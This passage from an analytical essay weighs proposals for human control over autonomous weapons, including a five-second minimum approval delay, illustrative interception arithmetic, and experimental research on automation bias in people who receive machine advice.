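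Wood therefore borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "firing loop", where someone or something carries out the rules for an attack, and the "policy loop", where people set those rules. He thinks that meaningful control depends on the policy loop. Suppose an anti-tank weapon uses radar, sound and ground vibration to tell tanks from cars, but cannot tell them from bulldozers. Its handler can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out on their machines. The handler can also require several sensors to agree before it attacks, load a list of markings it must not strike, or set it to switch off after an hour. Each of these choices rules out some wrong attacks before the weapon is launched.

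Wood then distinguishes "will-extending" systems from "will-offloading" ones. A commander who sends a weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in a particular grid square has made the decision, and the weapon extends the commander's will. An analyst who defers to a targeting program has handed over the decision, even if they formally approve every strike. Wood stresses that the machine's recommendation comes first and frames whatever the person thinks afterwards.

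He does not discuss minimum delays, but this part of his argument applies to them, because a mandatory pause begins only once the recommendation is on the screen. If he is right, an operator who approves a strike after five seconds may exercise less control than a commander who set careful limits on a weapon that nobody is watching.

Wood's idea of control is very permissive. He says that a man who fires a gun blindly into the air still has meaningful control of it but is using that control negligently. On this definition, a weapon can be under control while its user is reckless, so showing that it was under control does little to establish that the attack was acceptable. Wood acknowledges this. He relies on the other rules of war to forbid reckless uses, and says his argument is not necessarily in favour of autonomous weapons. He also assumes that users act in good faith and know what the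 weapons can and cannot do, and he excludes systems that keep learning in the field.

*Meaningful Human Command* (S. Kate Devitt, 2023) offers a more practical proposal for making the decision earlier. Devitt starts from much the same psychology as Sharkey, though she notes that researchers dispute how neatly the mind divides into fast and slow thinking. Training can speed up the use of rules of thumb, but in her view nothing can speed up reflective reasoning. Sharkey concludes that operators must have time to reflect during the attack, while Devitt concludes that people should reflect beforehand, when nobody is rushing them.

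Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients set out what treatment they should receive once they can no longer decide. In an "advance control directive", people with the authority to command would authorise what an autonomous system may do in future situations that are too fast, or too slow and uneventful, for anyone to supervise properly. They would prepare by working with the system through its development, trials and exercises. Simulations would slow down fast engagements so that they could work through each decision, and speed up slow missions such as long undersea patrols. Those who signed the directive would answer for the results.

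Devitt offers a method for writing such directives but does not say what they should permit. The medical comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a patient gives instructions about their own body, while a commander's directive would decide what happens to other people, who have not agreed to it.

Others doubt that a person belongs at the end of the process. An article in War on the Rocks argues that a human in the loop sometimes makes a system perform worse, for instance when a ship must defend itself faster than a person can act, and that the appearance of control can distract people from better ways to make AI weapons safe. Wesley and Poynton, in Small Wars Journal, keep more of a role for people but also put the main decision early.

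### Cases nobody planned for

Critics who want control at the moment of attack reply that planners cannot foresee what a weapon will meet. Amoroso and Tamburrini call the alternative the Dutch, or "wider loop", approach, because it places control with the commanders who plan an operation. They say it helps little with targets of opportunity, which by definition nobody listed in advance. They find it deeply problematic where civilians are present, since nothing restrains the weapon after launch. Bode and Watts accept that design and testing matter but regard control at the point of use as decisive.

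Wood imagines a smart thermostat that adjusts his office to how warm he feels. One day he wears a thick sweater, so it lowers the temperature, which is bad for a visiting colleague with a medical condition. Wood argues that the thermostat was under his control all along and that he simply forgot about his colleague. His critics could accept every detail and still conclude that he lacked control, because somebody in the room would have noticed the colleague shivering. In a real case from air defence, people had decided in advance which criteria Patriot would use to recognise an anti-radiation missile, and in 2003 it shot down a British Tornado that met them.

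The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept approval mode for targets that people selected in planning, because they think people have already made the real decision. Wood accepts that the further a weapon travels from its user in space and time, the more precautions the user will probably have to take. He also quotes Heather Roff, whom he counts among the staunchest critics of autonomous weapons, as saying that meaningful human control was never about direct physical control. The remaining dispute is mostly about how well planners can predict who and what will be in the area. They can predict this fairly well for an empty stretch of sea, but much less well for airspace that friendly aircraft are using to return home.

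### What the defenders of a minimum can answer

Viteznik accepts much of what Sharkey, Bode and Watts say. Her ARI paper adopts Bode and Watts's conditions for meaningful oversight, and Sharkey also lists sufficient time among his requirements. Since she never claimed that time was enough, she can reply that rejecting a minimum time because it does not guarantee control would leave operators with even less.

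That answer counters the charge that five seconds is too short, but officials may still treat five seconds as enough. Congress could begin to address that risk by building on her ARI article, in which she calls human judgement below the minimum "presumptively unreliable" but makes no matching claim about judgement above it. The law could treat a shorter window as evidence that nobody was in control, without treating a longer one as proof that somebody was. Viteznik does not propose such a clause. She also does not directly answer Sharkey's complaint about approval mode, which is more about the single recommendation than the time available to consider it.

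Her case against Wood and Devitt is stronger. She agrees that people should exercise control early, so she wants developers to certify AI systems before the Pentagon buys them. But she doubts that early control is enough for machine-learning systems, which can fail in unfamiliar conditions, as Maven did in Ukraine. Wood's handler can plan around the bulldozers because the handler knows the weapon confuses them with tanks. Nobody can plan around a confusion that testing never revealed, but a person watching the attack might notice it.

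The hardest case for Viteznik's proposal is a weapon that has lost its radio link. She calls jammed communications the strongest military reason for autonomy, and also the situation in which a mistake is most dangerous, because nobody can step in. A five-second minimum does not help there, since no operator is connected to use the time. Either the weapon holds its fire or a commander has waived the rule beforehand, and after a waiver the only human control left is the kind that Wood and Devitt describe. Congress could require any waiver to limit the area, duration and types of target, but Viteznik asks only that the commander notify Congress.

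## The case that a fixed delay costs more than it saves

A mandatory pause gives time to the attacker as well as the operator. Many officers, ministers and arms makers believe that a crew forced to wait five seconds will miss interceptions it needed, and that this would do more harm than the occasional wrong shot. How far that is true depends on how fast the threats are, how many arrive together and how often the machine is wrong.

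### Raids, rivals and jammed links

The US military automated its air defences because of mass attacks. The work began after the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, and the threat of atomic bombers sped it up, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Patriot and Aegis have automatic modes for raids so large that they would overwhelm human operators.

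Attackers can now mount such raids every day. At the height of the Iran war they launched 700 offensive drones a day, according to the UK government's June 2026 announcement *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces*. Attackers have good reason to bunch the drones together, because a single crew could study each one in turn if they were spread evenly over 24 hours, about two minutes apart.

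The argument from numbers is weaker for forces on the attack. Major Ben Schiff, a US Army software officer, works on the data network for NATO's planned defence line of drones and sensors along the Russian and Belarusian borders. Armies do not have a million pilots to fly a million drones, he said, according to the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, relaying *Politico*. Yet Schiff wants to automate the dull parts of the flight and leave people to decide what the drone hits. Approving a target takes much less labour than flying to it. Ukraine uses about 200,000 drones a month, by the British government's figure. Five seconds of approval for each would take about 280 hours a month, less than two full-time jobs.

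A second worry is that the enemy will not wait. Armin Papperger, who runs the German arms maker Rheinmetall, says that a person takes the final decision in every system the company makes, and he wants global rules to keep it that way. But he warns that if one army lets AI take that decision, others could face enormous pressure to follow, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Standart's *Шефът на „Райнметал“ предупреди* (2026). In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, said he would delegate authority to machines only for "things that go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber attacks, according to ZDNet's *UK bans fully autonomous weapons after Elon Musk letter*.

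Work's line is easier to defend than a general appeal to what the enemy does. An enemy who doesn't wait benefits only when the human decision is the slowest step, or when two weapons are racing each other. A drone that has searched twenty minutes for a parked truck loses very little by waiting five seconds for approval. Speed also doesn't make the enemy's weapons accurate. In July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in that war, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026).

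Jamming is a harder problem. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off the pilot. If the law required a human to approve each target, a jammed drone could not attack at all, rather than attacking five seconds later. Supporters of autonomy therefore see the rule as a ban on the weapons that still work under jamming.

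But jamming can also make the machine's own judgement worse. On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia, which Ukraine blamed on Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times, in *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, that the Latvian military had discussed a theory that the drones were meant for a Russian oil facility and locked on to the Latvian one by themselves, possibly because jamming had confused them. If that is right, jamming prevented a human check and also increased the need for one.

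### Is the human worth waiting for?

Supporters of automation also point out that people make many of these mistakes on their own. CNAS cites an analysis of US operations in Afghanistan, which found that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused and that human operators made most of the misidentifications. CNAS also attributes the USS Vincennes' 1988 downing of an Iranian airliner to crew overload, and suggests that better automation might have prevented it.

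These figures show that human judgement is often poor, but they don't include an error rate for machines doing the same job, so they can't be used to decide which to trust. CNAS itself notes that the Pentagon has sometimes decided against autonomous weapons. The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, a munition that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers, passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high.

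In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, makes the fullest argument about human error. He thinks critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls fear. He relies on research that attributes almost 95 per cent of human decisions to fast, intuitive thinking, and expects the share to be even higher in combat.

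Heller discusses a standard example from critics of autonomous weapons, in which a soldier meets children playing with realistic toy guns. To hold fire, the soldier has to read their mother's expression as fear rather than anger, understand that the children are playing, infer that they are not taking part in the fighting, and lower the weapon in time. Heller then makes the scene more realistic. The soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has just seen a friend killed, and the boys are fifteen. Heller thinks this soldier is very likely to make a serious mistake. He concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the laws of war better than people do.

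That conclusion is a forecast, and it compares a soldier alone with a machine alone. A mandatory pause adds a person as a second check on the machine, which can be worth having even if the person has worse judgment, provided the two tend to make different mistakes. Heller's psychological argument also gives some support to a pause, because if people judge badly when they are thinking fast, it makes sense to give them time to think slowly. But his example of the exhausted recruit casts doubt on how much five seconds would help, since the recruit would still be afraid and short of sleep when the pause ended.

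Human intervention can make a system less safe. US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer holds the right angle more reliably than they can, and manual correction makes crashes more likely. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* cites this as a case where the system is more trustworthy than an elite pilot. The example doesn't carry over easily to identifying aircraft, because a catapult launch is nearly the same every time and its physics are known, while an unidentified track may be something the programmers never thought of, and an enemy may be trying to disguise it.

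### Britain and NATO in 2026

These arguments reached British ministers in the spring of 2026. The Financial Times reported on 30 May that some officials wanted to make human involvement in choosing targets optional. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the newspaper that there must always be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required", because its adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop".

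Carns said this was consistent with government policy. The Spanish news agency EFE thought it unclear whether he had announced a change, according to Swissinfo's *Reino Unido estudia usar armas autónomas que pueden disparar sin intervención humana*. The policy allows both readings. Since 2022 it has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, without explicitly requiring anyone to approve each shot. Carns added that some British missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them.

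British wording used to be firmer. In 2017 Mark Lancaster, who then held the same post, said it was right that "our weapons are operated by real people capable of making incredibly important decisions". A House of Lords committee urged caution in December 2023, and the government replied in 2024 that its priority was to maximise military capability against adversaries who "are unlikely to be as responsible", according to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI*. The government was blunter in its Defence Investment Plan of June 2026, writing that "Speed is decisive", as quoted in The National's *Britain's £15bn defence reset prepares for age of robot warfare* (2026).

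By September Britain had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and its third defence secretary since the start of the summer, as Drone Wars UK noted in *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). The new ministers have kept the funding and the official wording, and Carns's remark has not so far become policy. Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, has told Parliament that human involvement must remain when weapons detect, select and engage targets. He also said that Britain had joined the consensus on preparing a UN instrument on autonomous weapons, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. The states involved have not yet decided whether the instrument should be legally binding.

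Germany is having a similar argument in different words. Its defence ministry rejects weapons that operate outside human control and says the decision to use military force must stay with people in a responsible chain of command. It has not said whether a person must release each attack or whether one permission before the mission is enough, as Berliner Zeitung pointed out in *„Atomkrieg aus Versehen“* in November. Its guidelines, which Deutschlandfunk described in *Verteidigungsministerium legt Leitlinien für Nutzung Künstlicher Intelligenz in autonomen Waffensystemen vor* (2026), require that people be able to set and validate the rules of use, which suggests that one permission is enough.

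The German army has ordered loitering munitions, which circle over an area and can look for targets themselves. The Bundestag's research service has concluded that a human decision to start an operation does not give sufficient control over such a weapon, according to the Czech site Newstream (*Němci nasadí zbraně s AI a vyčkávací municí*). Marxsen (2026), in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, writes that the standard under international discussion still needs to be defined more precisely, and wants Germany to press for international rules.

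NATO has made its members' machines work together but has not settled whose rules apply when they do. In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, Oktenli (2026) imagines a shared network on which one ally requires a person to authorise every engagement, another permits autonomous attacks inside an approved area, and a third treats the same action as routine self-defence. He proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form and that the network apply the strictest one by default. An American law requiring a five-second pause could then slow down every ally on the network. An ally that would not accept this could leave the network or push to have the default removed.

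### A time budget

How much a pause costs in a given engagement is partly a matter of arithmetic. A crew has to launch early enough for the interceptor to meet the threat at a safe distance. So the time available for a decision is the threat's travel time from the point of detection to the last acceptable intercept point, minus the system's reaction time and the interceptor's flight time to that point:

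decision time = (detection range − intercept range) ÷ threat speed − reaction time − (intercept range ÷ interceptor speed)

Suppose the radar detects the threat at 25 kilometres, the crew must intercept it no nearer than 5 kilometres, the system needs 10 seconds to react, and the interceptor flies at 0.9 kilometres a second. These figures are illustrative and describe no real weapon. The interceptor needs about 5.6 seconds to fly 5 kilometres, so reaction and flight together take about 15.6 seconds.

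| Illustrative threat | Speed | Detected at | Time until it is 5 km away | Left for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drone | 0.05 km/s | 25 km | 400 s | 384 s |
| Jet or subsonic cruise missile | 0.3 km/s | 25 km | 67 s | 51 s |
| Fast missile | 1 km/s | 25 km | 20 s | 4 s |
| Cruise missile flying low | 0.3 km/s | 10 km | 17 s | 1 s |

A five-second pause makes little difference against the drone and leaves plenty of time against the jet. In the third row, the pause ends about half a second too late. Any target faster than roughly 0.97 kilometres a second leaves less than five seconds. The low-flying cruise missile is no faster than the jet, but it stays below the radar's horizon until it is close, and the crew then has about one second. A rule that exempted only fast targets would not cover it.

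An interceptor launched half a second too late can still hit its target. Without a pause, it would meet the fast missile about 7.1 kilometres out. After a five-second pause, they would meet at about 4.7 kilometres, slightly inside the 5-kilometre limit. Whether that is a disaster or a small added risk depends on the reason for the limit, such as keeping debris from falling on a town.

The interceptor's flight time also reduces the time available for a pause. In August 2026 a Latvian company showed NATO officials an interceptor drone that can reach 350 kilometres an hour, or about 0.1 kilometres a second, as CityNews reported in *Drone warfare is evolving faster than armies can adapt, experts warn* (2026). At that speed it would need 51 seconds to fly 5 kilometres, which leaves more than five minutes against the slow drone in the table but only about five seconds against the jet.

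In a mass attack, the delays add up because people review tracks one at a time. If ten of the 0.3 km/s threats appear together and an operator reviews each for five seconds, the reviews take 50 of the 51 seconds available, leaving no time for an eleventh track or the crew's other tasks. This is the best argument against a fixed delay per target, since it applies even to fairly slow threats.

The argument depends on the operator's attention, however, because the pauses can run at the same time. If each of ten tracks has its own five-second countdown, all ten end together and the crew still has 46 seconds to launch. That would satisfy the law even if the operator had looked properly at only one track. So in a raid, a legal minimum can take little time and be nearly useless, or it can secure a real review of every track and use up all the time available for defence. More operators would help,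 if the battery has them and can divide the tracks among them.

Another way to give the operator more time is to launch first and decide while the interceptor is in the air. Patriot operators can already abort a missile in flight. In the third row of the table, this would give the operator nearly ten seconds instead of four, less the time the abort takes. But it would put the operator back in veto mode, and each abort would waste an interceptor that the crew may need a minute later.

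### When a pause pays for itself

The time budget shows when a pause may cause a missed interception. Whether the pause is worth that risk also depends on what it might prevent. Let *p* be the share of the machine's recommendations that are wrong, *q* the chance that the pause stops a wrong shot that would otherwise have gone ahead, and *c* the chance that the pause loses an interception the crew needed. Let *L1* be the loss from a wrong shot and *L2* the loss from a missed interception.

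For an average recommendation, the pause then saves *p* × *q* × *L1* and costs (1 − *p*) × *c* × *L2*. It pays when

*p* × *q* × *L1* > (1 − *p*) × *c* × *L2*

The values in the table are invented, except for 2/11, the share of Patriot's engagements in the 2003 Iraq war that hit friendly aircraft. Losses are given as multiples of the loss from one wrong shot.

| Illustrative case | *p* | *q* | *c* | *L2* | Saved | Cost | Does it pay? |
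|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many friendly aircraft, few missiles | 2/11 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.045 | 0.008 | Yes |
| The same, but operators seldom use the pause | 2/11 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.009 | 0.016 | No |
| The same as the first, but a missed missile is ten times as bad as a wrong shot | 2/11 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.045 | 0.082 | No |
| Mass raid | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.003 | 0.050 | No |
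| Slow drone, minutes to spare | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.003 | 0 | Yes |

Suppose a wrong shot and a missed interception do equal harm, and *p*, the share of recommendations that are wrong, is 2/11. The pause then does more good than harm if the fraction of wrong shots it stops is more than 4.5 times the fraction of needed interceptions it loses. If only one recommendation in a hundred is wrong, that ratio must exceed 99, so a pause that loses more than about 1 per cent of needed interceptions does more harm than good even if it stops every wrong shot.

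The Patriot figure is a weak estimate of *p*. It is a share of engagements, whereas *p* is a share of recommendations, some of which crews may have refused. It also rests on only eleven cases. If these are treated as a random sample, two out of eleven is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. The required ratio is about 43 at the bottom of that range and slightly below one at the top.

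The value of *p* also changes with conditions, even for the same weapon. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that Patriot crews faced nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days of the 2003 war, amid 41,000 aircraft sorties. When friendly aircraft vastly outnumber missiles, even a small rate of misclassification produces a large share of wrong recommendations. In a mass raid, most of what the radar detects is hostile, so *p* falls, while *c* rises because the crew is short of time. The same battery could therefore be right to pause in the morning and wrong to pause at night, so a single fixed delay would be wrong in one of those conditions.

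New enemy tactics can also change *p*. CityNews reports that, according to a French parliamentary committee, each side in Ukraine takes an average of six weeks to develop a countermeasure to the other's new technology. An error rate from last year's trials may therefore be out of date.

The two losses vary just as much. A missed interception can kill people on the defender's own side, while a truck that escapes one attack can often be attacked the next day. Delay is therefore easier to justify for weapons used to attack, where *L2* is usually small. Location matters too. *Drone warfare with a moral code*, an Engelsberg Ideas essay by a former sceptic of autonomous weapons, points out that a mine tethered in a declared minefield raises easier questions than an autonomous system in a crowded city.

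When a drone is jammed, no operator can approve an attack, so a rule that requires approval blocks every attack, right or wrong, and *q* and *c* in the formula both equal one. The commander has to decide beforehand whether the drone may attack without a link. If a wrong strike is as bad as a missed one, it is worth letting the drone attack whenever it is right more than half the time. If a wrong strike is a hundred times as bad, as hitting an ally's oil facility could reasonably be, the drone has to be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

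Nobody has good numbers for most of these quantities, and *q* is the least known because it depends on what operators do with the extra seconds. The formula still helps show where people disagree. Opponents of a fixed delay tend to have mass raids in mind, while supporters tend to think of a crowded sky or a doubtful target on the ground, and each side can be right about its own case.

### Whether the exclusions answer the objection

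ARI replies that its proposal already exempts weapons that stop incoming munitions. This exemption is sensible given the time budget above, because nearly all threats that leave less than five seconds are incoming munitions. With those removed, *c* should be close to zero for most of what remains. Carns's "when required" would then differ from ARI's exemptions and waivers mainly in who defines the exceptions and whether the legislature hears about them.

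The 2003 record counts against this reply. Patriot shot down two friendly jets that year, a British Tornado that its software classified as an anti-radiation missile and a US Navy F/A-18 that it classified as a ballistic missile. An exemption based on the software's classification would have removed the pause in both cases. If the other nine engagements were against the nine ballistic missiles that Iraq fired, the exemption would have removed the pause in all eleven. The 2/11 error rate that makes a pause look worthwhile would then come entirely from engagements that the pause rule did not cover.

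The US Army's rules have the same weak point. Since the shootdowns, its crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, as Brookings reports from the Army's manual. They may use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically use automatic. The manual-mode rule protects a friendly jet if the system classifies it as an aircraft. If the system misclassifies the jet as an anti-radiation missile, as it did the Tornado, the crew may engage it in automatic mode and typically would.

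An exemption could depend on the time remaining instead of the target's classification. The system would calculate how many seconds remain before the last useful launch and skip the pause only if there were too few. On the illustrative figures, a track that appears at 25 kilometres and moves at 0.3 kilometres a second leaves 51 seconds, however the software classifies it, so the crew would keep its five-second pause. Speed and range come more directly from the radar than a classification does, so they should be harder to get wrong.

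An exemption by time would still fail in some cases. A false track may have a false speed, which would make the time calculation wrong too. If the radar picks up a friendly jet late, as it descends to a nearby runway, the crew may have no more time than they would with a real missile. The crew would also have to rely on the computer's estimate of how long they had to question its identification of the target. Even so, an exemption by time would be more likely than an exemption by label to preserve the pause for a misidentified aircraft, and it would also cover the slow, low cruise missile that an exemption by speed would miss.

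Larry Lewis, of the Center for Naval Analyses, suggests avoiding the dilemma by putting more of the risk on machines. Both Patriot crews in 2003 fired in what the system presented as self-defence. An uncrewed platform could use "tactical patience", moving closer to see whether a threat is real, though the platform would sometimes be lost. In the break-even rule, *L2* shrinks to the loss of a machine. This works for a drone on patrol, but not for a manned battery beside an air base, where waiting puts the crew and everyone on the base at risk.

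## Whether more time makes people reject wrong machine advice

The value of a mandatory pause depends heavily on *q*, the chance that the pause stops a wrong shot that would otherwise have been fired. There is no figure for *q* from combat. But for about thirty years psychologists have studied how people respond to bad advice from machines, and some have varied how long people had to decide.

Most experiments on time compare a tight deadline with a loose one or none, so they are only indirect evidence about mandatory pauses. Removing a deadline lets people answer when they are ready, whereas a mandatory pause in approval mode holds back people who are already ready. A designer can also leave the total time unchanged and have people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's advice.

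### Failing to look

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA on this line of research, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for an experiment of the same design. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map and responding to 100 events, such as a needle entering a red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

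Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Over the whole task, though, students with the aid did better, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84. Relying on the aid usually worked, which is partly why the habit is hard to break.

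The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94. Four of the six unannounced events involved gauges, and a gauge that nobody responded to stayed in the red for ten seconds, twice the minimum that ARI proposes for weapons. But the students were also steering, so they could not spend the full ten seconds looking at the gauges.

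Skitka wanted to know whether people who follow a wrong instruction have seen the contrary evidence and discounted it, or never looked at it. She asked 70 students to imagine flying an airliner when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in one engine, but the gauges showed that the other was failing. Skitka told the students how reliable each source was and asked which engine they would shut down. They generally followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Because these students weighed the two readings sensibly when they had both in front of them, she concluded that the students in the flight task had probably failed to check the gauges.

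This is encouraging for supporters of a pause, because it suggests operators who look at contradictory evidence will often act on it. But the students in the engine scenario had nothing else to do, and the experimenter showed them both readings. A pause gives operators time to look for the evidence but doesn't direct them to it.

In another experiment, Skitka had 144 students do the flight task alone or in pairs. She told some of them that they must verify every instruction from the aid, and for half of the crews the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with each instruction. Neither measure reduced errors, nor did adding a second crew member. Explaining automation bias to the students beforehand did help. They followed an average of 2.59 out of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But they still followed more than four in ten, and the explanation did not reduce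 the number of events they missed.

Professional pilots showed a similar weakness when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested them in simulated flights. Trying to make some pilots feel more accountable made no significant difference to their performance, but pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and less likely to make errors. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. An operator who spent a pause going over the engagement from memory could be reassured by a reading that never appeared.

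### Working against a deadline

Viteznik claims that time pressure worsens automation bias, based partly on the 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) cite the same review only for a theory that time pressure adds to people's mental load and so makes them rely more on the machine. They describe the experimental results as mixed, with some researchers finding more reliance under time pressure and others finding less. Kahn and colleagues, in their comparison of Patriot and Aegis, also list time constraints among the factors that can either worsen or reduce automation bias.

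Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all of them doctors. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, then did it again two weeks later with an AI program's estimate shown. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The program was real, and its estimates were accurate for about half of the images and well off for many of the others. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, a threshold that matters for a DNA test.

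In 38 of the 560 assessments made with the program's help, or about 7 per cent, a participant whose unaided estimate had been right followed the program to a wrong one. Half of these cases occurred with the countdown and half without it, but the countdown increased the average error from 19 percentage points to 28.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far the program pulled people towards its estimate:

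reliance = |final − own first estimate| ÷ (|final − program's estimate| + |final − own first estimate|)

A person who ignored the program would score 0, and one who adopted its estimate would score 1. Someone who first estimated 20 per cent, saw the program's 40 and settled on 30 would score 0.5. The average score was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. The difference is statistically significant but small. In the example, it would move the final estimate from 29.6 to 30.8 per cent.

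An operator either approves a shot or does not, so the frequency of wrong answers matters more than their size, and the countdown did not change that frequency. This result is far from conclusive. With so few cases, the data would also fit a true difference of about four percentage points in either direction. Some participants may have changed their estimates simply because people seldom judge an image identically two weeks apart. Rosbach and colleagues add that pathologists normally feel hurried because they have many cases, and that a countdown may not reproduce this pressure.

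The clearest evidence that hurry increases reliance comes from a simulated drone task. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues had people find targets with an automated aid, varying the time available and the aid's reliability. People under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved overall results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was unreliable. Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure might help people who ignore good automation.

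If that is right, giving operators more time could also lead them to refuse more correct recommendations. The break-even formula leaves out this loss, because *c* covers only the interceptions lost to the delay. Extra doubt can do more harm when the weapon is more accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that a pause leads operators to refuse a quarter of the wrong recommendations they would have accepted, and one in a hundred of the right ones. If 18 recommendations in 100 are wrong, the pause prevents about 4.5 wrong shots and 0.8 needed ones. If only one in 100 is wrong, it prevents 0.25 wrong shots and about one needed shot.

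When automation is optional, people under time pressure also use it more often. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues asked 16 people, mostly from MIT, to match missiles to missions in five minutes. In the hurried version, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan the strike again. The odds that a participant would use the planning program doubled, while overall performance did not change significantly. Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the program after the new orders but had been too rushed to think of it. The program's plans were always valid, though rarely the best possible, so the experiment does not show whether hurried people accept wrong advice. It also cannot separate the effect of time pressure from that of the extra work the new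 orders created.

More time may help people move away from a machine's answer once it has anchored their own judgement. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment by Rastogi and others in which people predicted students' performance with AI help, and those with less time found it harder to move away from the AI's prediction. They also cite research on shoppers' price judgements that found no significant effect of time pressure on anchoring. These results suggest that hurry often makes people rely more on a machine, but not always, and Rosbach's figures suggest the effect can be small.

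### A decision to kill with no deadline

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, set no deadline. They asked 135 people to play the operator of an armed drone, after reminding them that mistakes could kill children. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each place as containing enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant chose from memory which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and the participant chose again and then decided whether to launch a missile.

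The robot's advice was random, although the participants did not know that. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time. When the robot contradicted them, they reversed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent, little better than chance. When the robot agreed, they kept their answer 98.8 per cent of the time.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how well people told good objections from bad ones. If first answers were as accurate in the contradicted cases as in the rest, participants gave up about 72 per cent of their wrong answers when contradicted, but also about 53 per cent of their right ones, so they had only a limited sense of when they were mistaken.

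Participants could deliberate over the image for as long as they wanted, but unlimited time did not protect them from bad advice. It could not have helped much, because the symbol had already gone. The students in Skitka's engine scenario, by contrast, had the contradictory reading in front of them. A Patriot operator usually has some evidence on the screen, such as the track's speed, height and IFF response, and a pause is more useful when more of that evidence bears on the mistake.

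Confidence also explains some of the participants' behaviour. Those who stood by their first answer had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, against 49 for those who gave way. Those who gave way were no more confident after switching. Deferring to a partner that seems competent is not obviously irrational for someone who feels close to guessing, and participants who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred more. The robot had said that it could be wrong, but nobody told the participants how well it had done in earlier rounds, so they could not discover that its advice was worthless. A crew with records of its system's mistakes would be better able to judge that system's advice.

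### Judging before the advice appears

Holbrook's participants committed to an answer before they heard from the robot, but most still gave way when it disagreed. People did much better in an experiment at West Point, the US military academy, that also made them judge first.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets, tested in May 2025, with 702 young, university-educated people from Horowitz and Kahn's 2022 survey experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, by comparing the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail with a guide. They then received a recommendation, which was attributed to an AI or a human analyst and was right or wrong at random, and could keep or change their answer. In some rounds they received no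 recommendation.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9 per cent of all rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians, based on a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as age and practice scores.

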